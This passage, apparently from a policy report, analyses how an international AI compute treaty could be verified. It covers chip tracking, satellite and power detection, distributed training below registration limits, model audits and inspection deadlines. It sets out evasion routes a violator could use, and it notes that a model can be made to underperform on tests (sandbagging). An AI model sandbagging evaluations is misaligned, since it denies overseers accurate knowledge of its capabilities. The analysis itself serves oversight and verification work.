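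As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation, the treaty has to lower its ceiling. Monitoring declared chips then costs more, because more owners could break the rules, but inspectors still deal with chips they know about. If they can't tell what a facility is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

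The search for hidden chips has no such fallback. A smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to fail before the other two tasks do. Their confidence about those tasks rests partly on drastic last resorts, and they leave out the legal and commercial obstacles to using these measures.

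### What can records and satellites find?

Public records account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and nearly 3.4 million belonged to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. They think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, a million chips could reach even the highest proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, in 29 days.

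Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, though it was looking only for the largest facilities.

Satellite images can help locate data centres. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier that searches for them in such images. It found every facility in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and a classifier that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

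Cooling gives a physical reason to expect the drop, though. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

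The table sets these sizes beside the time each facility would need to reach three of the proposed ceilings, at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 292 days | 8 years | 800 years |

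A facility just too small for satellites to find reliably would take about eight years to exceed a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only about three days to exceed one of 10^24 FLOP. Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing the highest limits but very little in enforcing the lowest.

Electricity use gives a second clue. A data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high, steady demand, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. At 0.1 MW, the sites with steady demand also include millions of ordinary businesses with refrigerators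 or machines that run all night.

Power records complement satellite images because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission, but inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation to get power records, and a cheating government could refuse it.

#### How firm is the figure of 10,000?

The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis of public information. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller facilities are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

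The figure is also for a facility that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain. They can't rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A facility that large would matter for the highest ceilings too, since 100,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in 292 days.

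### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments focus on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on detecting secret data centres, mainly because few companies can make the chips. Chips are also closer than buildings to what a treaty is meant to regulate. Secret sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let developers train one model across many sites.

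The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a treaty could use this concentration. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any plant that inspectors couldn't track.

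Inspectors at chip plants could also check whether the declared output was plausible. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating the most chips a plant could make from its floor area and number of lithography machines. If the plant reported far fewer, inspectors would ask it to account for the difference.

If tracking worked perfectly, the treaty body would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, no more chips could reach secret sites, and the chips already there would age and break. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a government to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. A lower treaty limit would make simpler chips useful and a secret factory more practical, though still easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

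Chip tracking would have to be extremely accurate to enforce a low ceiling. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. A violator would need only 0.05% of that output, or about 400 chips, to match the 1,000 H100s in the worked example. To reach 10^27 FLOP in 292 days, it would need 5%. If records missed one chip in a thousand, a violator could therefore obtain enough untracked chips to break a low ceiling, but not a high one.

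The shipments also show how quickly any count of the world's chips goes out of date. One supplier's deliveries in one quarter equalled 4% of the 20.2 million chips in the earlier count. That count does not include gaming chips or ordinary processors, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether anyone could use those to break a treaty.

### Whistleblowers, customs records and payments

People and paperwork can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. Wasil and colleagues suggest that employees, contractors and local residents could report suspicious activity in return for protection and perhaps a reward. They base this on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. In 2016, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and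 $83 million in awards.

A government running a secret project could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. Interviews work only if inspectors know whom to interview, so they would be more useful for noticing that engineers had moved from a declared laboratory to an unexplained project than for finding a project whose staff had never appeared on any list.

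Customs records could show where chips have gone. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, inspectors would have a reason to look there. The United States already makes similar checks on defence exports through its Blue Lantern programme, investigating some buyers before a sale and some deliveries afterwards. Customs records don't cover chips that a country made for itself or imported before the records began, so this method would help least with a country that had its own chip industry.

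Banks could also help find undeclared chips by flagging large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do for transactions that suggest money laundering. Wasil and colleagues describe a bank report from the early 2010s that uncovered an international bribery scheme and helped the authorities seize more than $100 million. At $30,000 each, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million, a conspicuous purchase for a small company but not for a large government.

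None of these methods depends on the size of a building, so they could help where satellites fail. But their success against fraud and bribery is only indirect evidence that they would expose a secret government project. They also give inspectors leads rather than proof, so inspectors would still have to visit to find out what the chips were doing.

### Many small sites linked together

A violator could also divide the chips among several places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own computers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Satellites would easily find sites that large, so the difficult case for a treaty is a run across many small sites.

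The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its 16-H100 registration limit to each cluster. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The drafters chose that speed because it is slower than the links inside data centres but faster than almost any internet connection outside them.

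MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) pointed out a gap in this rule. A developer could train one model across many sites, each too small to require registration on its own. The treaty would already forbid this, because the chips would be working together. But inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove that it was connected to others, and the owner could deny the connection.

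#### What has anyone trained this way?

Developers have openly trained several models over the internet, and the largest have come close to the lowest proposed ceiling. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper compares it with two earlier internet-trained models and two trained in conventional data centres. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token.

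| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | In a data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
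| Llama 2 70B | In a data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, while Covenant-72B slightly outscored both data-centre models. However, Covenant-72B did worse than both on four of the other six tests. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, the result suggests that training over the internet need not reduce performance much at this scale.

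Covenant-72B used almost half the compute that the lowest ceiling allows, but its volunteers would each have exceeded the registration limit. Each contributed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. INTELLECT-1 is a better example of training at sites that fall below the limit. Its developers used up to 112 H100s at 14 sites, or eight per site, and reached six times the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty requires approval and monitoring.

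Some larger models have used little compute. Import AI (2025) reported that DiLoCoX's developers said they could pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model on clusters connected at one gigabit per second. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an "early pretraining run" of a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100s in five American data centres. At the roughly 30% utilisation that Cruz reports, those chips would need about seven years to perform 10^24 FLOP. These runs show that developers can split a large model across distant machines, but not that they can gather enough chips to train it fully.

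Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models of the time. The compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI still thought internet-based runs were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

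Training over the internet would reach a treaty limit much sooner than it would match the leading models. If runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would pass 10^24 FLOP within about three months and 10^25 within about a year, but would need two and a half years to pass 10^27. However, these projects had no reason to hide, and a treaty would deprive them of public recruitment and easy access to new chips. A government could still use better methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind system for training across distant data centres that needs less bandwidth and tolerates hardware failures better.

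#### What does MIRI's simulation predict?

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how far a well-funded violator could go using only sites below the 16-H100 limit and ordinary broadband. The simulation reduces the value of the compute for two reasons. Copies of a model drift apart when they train separately and exchange only compressed updates, so some of the work is wasted. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal.

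The results below are for runs of up to about two years. The last column shows how much compute an ordinary data centre would need to train an equally good model.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Sites | Equivalent in one data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

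The setup in the last row costs about 2,400 times as much as the one in the first row but provides only 16 times as much useful compute. Small linked sites are therefore a serious problem for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but using them to evade a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be very expensive.

The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest run = 1 / (growth in hardware efficiency + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

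If chips, methods and budgets all improve quickly, a developer who waits will overtake one who started earlier. At current rates, the formula puts the longest worthwhile training run at about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow the yearly improvements to 6%, 50% and 3%, which raises the limit to 740 days. A treaty that slowed AI progress would therefore make long, slow violations more worthwhile, though it would also give inspectors and whistleblowers more time to discover them.

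Rahman based the simulation's main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training separately. Some of the predicted runs involve models up to 300 times larger than those in the experiments and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the violator has enough good training data, which is doubtful for the largest runs. He considers the finding that such runs could cross the proposed thresholds robust, but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The study was one of six that MIRI presented at a workshop on AI governance in July 2026.

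#### Would a memory limit close the gap?

MIRI proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than an H100, so a site could stay below the computing limit and still hold a far larger model. According to Rahman, this rule would reduce the largest model that one unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The lower figure works out to roughly 14 bytes of memory per parameter, because training must store gradients and other working values as well as the weights.

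The rule works rather like a parameter limit on each site. A violator could train a smaller model for longer or divide a larger one between sites, but would lose efficiency either way. In April, MIRI said the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published in May, gave the same fivefold increase in sites but estimated the extra cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of estimates come from the simulation, and nobody has tested the rule in practice.

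The memory limit would do much less to enforce the ceiling in MIRI's own treaty. A model of 91 billion parameters is about the best size for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so a violator aiming for that amount has little use for more memory. In the simulation, the cheapest way to reach 10^24 FLOP already complies with the memory limit. The limit is useful because it makes it harder to go far beyond the ceiling, but MIRI overstates its effect by saying it "closes the distributed training loophole".

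MIRI also expects whistleblowers to expose these networks, because a frontier-scale run would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites. That argument is strong for very large runs but weak for a run at two sites.

Rahman rates six possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Response | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
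|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections for everyone | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. These are his judgements, not results of the simulation, and he rates none of the responses as highly effective against a government. The registry may be the most important, because training across many sites wastes compute and so takes more chips, which are harder to keep unregistered. But location checks depend on security features that many existing chips lack, and newer training methods can combine different types of chip in one run. A violator could therefore add old, unregistered chips to a run until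 most of the old chips wear out.

Evidence from a short-notice inspection of one site might lead inspectors to the rest, but closing that site wouldn't necessarily stop the run, because some newer training methods can continue when a site drops out. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

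## What can an audit of a finished model show?

Searches for hidden chips become less reliable as the ceiling falls, so a treaty body would also want evidence from the models themselves. An auditor with a model's file can count its parameters exactly and test what the model can do. But the file doesn't record how much compute the training used, and an auditor can examine only the models the treaty body knows about.

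### Counting the parameters

A model file stores the parameters in grids of numbers called arrays, and usually lists each array's dimensions and number format. An array with 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns holds about 235 million parameters. The inspector's program counts the model's parameters by multiplying the dimensions of each array and adding up the results.

The program has to allow for quantised files that pack eight 4-bit parameters into each 32-bit number. If it counted only the stored numbers, it would find an eighth of the true total. Inspectors should also load the model on an isolated machine and ask it some questions. If it works without any other files or a network connection, they know that the owner hasn't left part of it out.

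Developers often treat the number of layers and their width as trade secrets, so they would want the parameters counted without revealing either. One option is confidential computing. The owner and the inspectors could agree on a short counting program, run it on a protected chip and release only the total or whether it is below the ceiling.

Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this to be available soon, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Both sides might therefore prefer to use a computer they have inspected together, in a room with no outside connection. Counting takes little computing power, so this room could be far smaller than the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for checking training.

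### Is the audited file the one in use?

A developer could show inspectors a 30-billion-parameter model and serve customers a larger one. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that the model in service is the one whose parameters they counted. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which protected hardware signs a report that includes hashes of the model's weights and code, and users receive a signed statement with each output confirming that it came from the audited model.

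Without secure hardware, inspectors could compare the public service's answers with those of the audited file, much as they would with a network tap. Li cites a study that did this for 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's original weights. The test needed only about ten samples per question. The result shows that a company can offer a service that differs from the published model without telling its customers. A difference doesn't prove that the service is using a larger model, because the company may have quantised or fine-tuned the original.

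Every update to a model would require another check. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, so the developer would have to file a new one and the inspectors would have to count the parameters again. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that frequent updates already make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified old one. The study was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but its recommendations are not the Commission's position. Developers may also move to continuous training, which has no clear finishing point. Inspectors would then need to check models at random between releases.

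### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic seal that hides the weights but prevents anyone from changing them unnoticed. The developer can later prove that a particular answer came from the sealed model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system of this kind for commercial AI services. Song objects to trusted hardware because users have to rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware. Rerunning a request avoids that, but it requires the weights, the full input and the random seed. Customers of a closed model have none of these. A treaty could give inspectors all three, so rerunning requests may be more practical for them than for customers.

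Inspectors would need proofs for only a random sample of answers. If 1% of a service's answers came from a forbidden model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The developer would have to commit to all the answers before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen.

These proofs still take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, though checking took only 2.4 seconds. The paper's method takes milliseconds because it checks values along a path through the network instead of proving every operation, but each proof reveals some of the weights.

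Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, while Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75. At those rates, proving 1,000 tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 15 minutes with zkLLM and 14 to 23 seconds with Sable. But Sable ran on a faster processor and doesn't yet hide the weights.

Song's system does hide the weights, and it works with the ordinary floating-point arithmetic that commercial services use. Proving a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on one graphics processor. With the default settings, a proof can be accepted even if just under half of the computation or output tokens break the rules. Lowering that share to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the system would need outside testing before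 governments relied on it.

Song also keeps the number of layers and their width secret, so a treaty body would have to count the parameters separately and link the count to the same commitment. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the developer declares the model's architecture and commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The developer then proves how well the committed model scores on them. Since the architecture determines the number of parameters, a valid proof would also confirm the model's size.

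Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations in the network. The system does not prove how the developer trained the model, because that would require proving every training step. An earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network, and training a large language model takes many thousands of steps.

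### Estimating size from outside

If a developer refuses an inspection, researchers can try to estimate a model's size through its public interface (API). In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this approach to find the exact width of several OpenAI models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $200 in queries. Width is related to total size but doesn't determine it, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

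Researchers have since tried other kinds of evidence. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates size under the newer restrictions. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) calculates a minimum size from how well a model remembers famous texts. Li's method, described earlier, uses obscure facts.

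| Study | What it estimates | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Width | OpenAI models and open models | Exact or nearly exact in most cases |
| Li | Total parameters | 93 open models | Half of the estimates within a factor of about 1.5; 72% within a factor of 2 |
| Nikolić | Minimum number of parameters | 19 dense and 16 mixture-of-experts (MoE) open models | Valid minimum for all 16 MoE models |
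| Ellis and colleagues | Total parameters | 32 open models | Average error of about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters |

The last figure applies only if the researchers already have an accurate estimate of the model's width. Ellis and colleagues' width estimates were off by 23% on average, so errors would probably be larger for a model nobody knew anything about. Their method also needs more than 200 billion tokens of queries for a model with billions of parameters, which a company would probably notice.

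None of these methods could enforce a precise ceiling. Given Li's threefold margin of error, a model with an estimated 60 billion parameters could plausibly have from 20 billion to 180 billion. Under a 30-billion-parameter limit, only estimates above about 90 billion would be strong evidence of a violation.

Nikolić's minimum suits a treaty better, because a minimum above the ceiling would be evidence of a violation. A lower minimum wouldn't clear the developer, though, since the true size could be much larger. Nikolić also assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size, which is reasonable for most commercial services but not for a government breaking a treaty. A violator could also keep the model off the internet so that outsiders couldn't query it.

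### Why doesn't the count reveal the training compute?

Training changes the values of a model's parameters but usually not their number. Two models with 30 billion parameters could therefore have files of the same size even if one took 100 times as much compute to train.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.56 trillion | 56 trillion |
| Training compute | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
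| Time on 1,000 H100s | 3 days | 292 days |
| Parameters | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| File size at two bytes per parameter | 60 GB | 60 GB |
| Predicted loss | 2.032 | 1.946 |

The times assume 40% utilisation, and the losses come from the corrected Chinchilla formula. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the first run uses a tenth of the allowed compute and the second uses ten times the limit, but an auditor who only counted parameters would find the same number in both models. The count would be even less informative if the developer had pruned the model or distilled it from a larger one.

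The loss does differ, so an auditor could measure a model's performance and estimate its training compute from that. Erben and colleagues suggest doing this for spot checks of models that developers declare to be clearly below a threshold. But the developer may have used better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, an auditor using a two-year-old formula would overestimate a new model's training compute about ninefold. A developer accused of exceeding the limit could claim such an improvement, and the auditor couldn't refute the claim from the weights alone.

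### Reconstructing compute from records

Auditors can get closer to the true total by examining the records of the training run. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate their compute with both formulas from the first section and that regulators compare the results.

| | Hardware-based method | Parameter-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Chips × peak speed × utilisation × time | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
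| Basic records | Chip use throughout the run, measured utilisation, chip model and number format | Active parameters and number of tokens for each stage of training |
| Further records | Separate figures for stages that used different number formats | Detailed architecture, lengths of the training texts and diagrams of how data moved between stages |
| Main weakness | Doesn't show what each operation was for, or include work done on someone else's chips | Requires commercially sensitive details |

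The simple parameter formula is usually accurate enough. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a detailed calculation that accounts for long texts. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simpler, reveals less about the model and works for any training technique. For very large clusters, they would accept averages instead of logs for each chip, since a run on 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour. Averages would be easier to manage but would give treaty inspectors less detail to compare with other evidence.

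The two methods normally agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer hadn't complied. For smaller gaps, a regulator could ask the developer for the underlying figures and an explanation.

Suppose a developer hands over the 30-billion-parameter model and says it trained the model on 0.56 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives 10^23 FLOP. If the logs show 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 40 days, the hardware method gives about 1.4 × 10^24, nearly 14 times as much. The developer may have trained on many more tokens than it declared, or used the same chips to train another model. There could also be a legal explanation, such as failed experiments that the treaty doesn't count, but the auditor would need to see the logs for those experiments before accepting it.

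If training with the declared numbers of parameters and tokens would have required far more compute than the listed chips could have supplied, some of the training may have happened on chips missing from the records. Auditors would then have a reason to search for another data centre.

Smaller violations are much harder to identify by comparing the two estimates. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could use 1.9 × 10^24 and understate the number of tokens so that the parameter method gave 0.95 × 10^24. The estimates would then differ by a factor of two, which can also happen in an honest run.

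Erben and colleagues would use the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which gives more weight to the smaller number. If the estimates were 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the result would be about 1.8 × 10^24. That may be acceptable when a regulator is deciding which models to examine, but under a treaty it would reward a developer for understating one of the figures. A treaty body would do better to use the higher estimate until the developer explained the difference.

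Electricity use offers a third comparison. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses about 1 megawatt, so a 29-day run should use about 700 megawatt-hours. A bill for several times that amount would suggest that the chips ran for longer or that the facility had more of them.

None of these comparisons would expose a developer who invented a token count, chip logs and energy figures that all agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect fraudulent reporting. To check whether the records are true, inspectors would need access to the hardware or independent evidence, such as the saved snapshots and partial reruns that Shavit proposes.

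### What EU law requires developers to record

The EU's AI Act already requires some of the documents that such an audit would use. Under its Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must record details including each model's architecture and number of parameters. Erben and colleagues quote further requirements from the annex, which cover the computational resources used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and known or estimated energy consumption.

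Developers must keep this documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. This duty covers general-purpose models both below and above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model meets or will meet the threshold must also notify the Commission within two weeks and provide supporting evidence.

These requirements would give auditors figures for both formulas, but they don't amount to treaty verification. The Commission can ask for more information, but it mostly depends on what developers write down. Erben and colleagues see underreporting compute and not reporting the model at all as the two main ways a developer could avoid the rules. Comparing records could expose underreported compute if the developer was careless, but it wouldn't help with a model that was never reported.

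Before an audit, the treaty's parties would also have to agree on which compute to count. Erben and colleagues would exclude compute used for failed experiments and for generating reusable text with other models. They acknowledge that excluding the generated text fits awkwardly with the AI Act's treatment of synthetic data, so two honest auditors could reach different totals from the same records.

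### Models that nobody shows to the auditor

The greatest weakness of an after-the-fact audit is that a developer can keep a model secret. Counting the parameters of every declared model wouldn't reveal an undeclared one that a government had trained for its own use. The outside estimates wouldn't find it either, because they require access to a working service.

A hidden copy of a declared model would be even harder to find. The 91-billion-parameter model takes about a month to train on 1,000 H100s, but its file could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 25 minutes. Copying also leaves none of the large physical traces that training does, such as a month of high electricity use. Inspectors could therefore watch the owner delete the original without knowing whether another copy existed.

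Running the model takes only three H100s. An unmonitored site at the draft treaty's limit of 16 could run five copies at once. Heavy use by millions of people would require many more chips, but a government might want the model for only a small group of scientists or military planners.

Scher and Thiergart recognise that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, so they suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre under strong security and watching that data centre closely. This could work for models made after a treaty takes effect, if the treaty body knows about them from the start. It can't recover copies that left earlier, and it offers little protection if the government responsible for the security wants a secret copy.

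Chip records would help auditors find undeclared models. If a data centre's records show a month of training on 1,000 H100s, auditors can demand to see the resulting model. If the owner says the run failed, the auditors can ask for its saved files. The records wouldn't reveal a copied model running elsewhere, but they would give auditors a list of training runs to compare with the models they had seen.

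### Where audits do better than chip monitoring

Inspectors can't monitor a training run that has already happened, so audits would be the main way to deal with models made before a treaty. The treaty body could ask each owner to register existing models, count their parameters and file a hash of the weights. If a developer later claimed that an unfamiliar model predated the treaty, inspectors could check whether its hash had been filed.

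Registering model hashes would be particularly useful under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which lets people keep using existing models but limits further training. A new hash would show that somebody had changed a registered model, but not how much compute the change took. The training history of older models would often be harder to establish. Developers rarely publish their training compute, according to Erben and colleagues, who still expect any major developer to keep careful internal accounts of it.

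Audits can also test claims about where a model came from. Li found that models with a shared origin tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts, which helped to distinguish models built from the same weights from those trained separately. Li also cites a method that detected distillation with over 94% accuracy by examining which experts an MoE model used. If a developer declared a small training run but an audit showed that the model derived from a much larger model, a treaty that counted earlier training could include the larger model's training. These tests would need further work before they could support an accusation against a government, because similar training data might also produce similar mistakes.

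The biggest advantage of auditing a finished model is that auditors can test its capabilities directly. Compute and parameter limits both allow a model that is small and takes little compute to train but is unexpectedly dangerous, and a test might reveal the danger. Liang and colleagues' approach of sealing the weights before choosing the questions would also stop a developer from training the model on the answers.

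However, test results can be misleading. Erben and colleagues note that scores depend on how testers phrase the questions and how much help they give the model. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, and a developer can deliberately make a model perform badly (known as sandbagging). Scher and Thiergart also consider the science of evaluations too immature to verify many important properties, even if inspectors know they have the right model. The treaty body would have good grounds to act if a test found a dangerous ability, but much weaker grounds to conclude that the model is safe if it found none.

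## How much warning does each check give, and what does it cost?

Tests of a finished model can reveal that someone has trained something dangerous, but too late to prevent the training. A check's warning time is the time between the discovery of a forbidden run and the run's completion. It depends mainly on how many chips the violator uses. The table assumes H100s at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What could stop the run before 10^24 |
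|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Yearly visits |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Weekly visits |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Continuous monitoring, with power to stop the chips the same day |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Approval in advance and a physical block |

Scher and colleagues give 730 days for 16 H100s because they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which matches the chip's peak 16-bit speed. A violator who trained in 8-bit at 40% utilisation would need only half of each time listed in the table.

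Regular visits work if the gap between them, plus the time it takes to stop the chips, is shorter than the run. If a run at a 16-chip site began the day after a yearly visit, the inspector would still have about four years to stop it at the next one. With 1,000 chips, weekly visits would leave three weeks, but monthly visits could miss the whole run. These estimates understate the risk from small sites, because inspectors can visit only sites they know about, and several linked sites train faster than one.

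The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also sets deadlines that a violator could exploit. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach 10^24 FLOP within each deadline.

| Deadline | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 120 days to declare clusters after the treaty takes effect | 240 |
| 90 days between updates to the chip register | 325 |
| 5 days to answer another country's concern | 5,800 |
| 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site | 29,000 |

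A dispute could use up the last two periods one after the other, and the treaty's council would also need time to decide. For clusters of more than a few thousand chips, the treaty therefore depends on inspectors and equipment already on site. A higher ceiling would allow much more time, since 100,000 H100s need 292 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

### Stopping a run before it finishes

If a developer declares a run, inspectors get warning before training starts. Under the draft treaty, the developer would submit all of its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. During training, the treaty's technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour.

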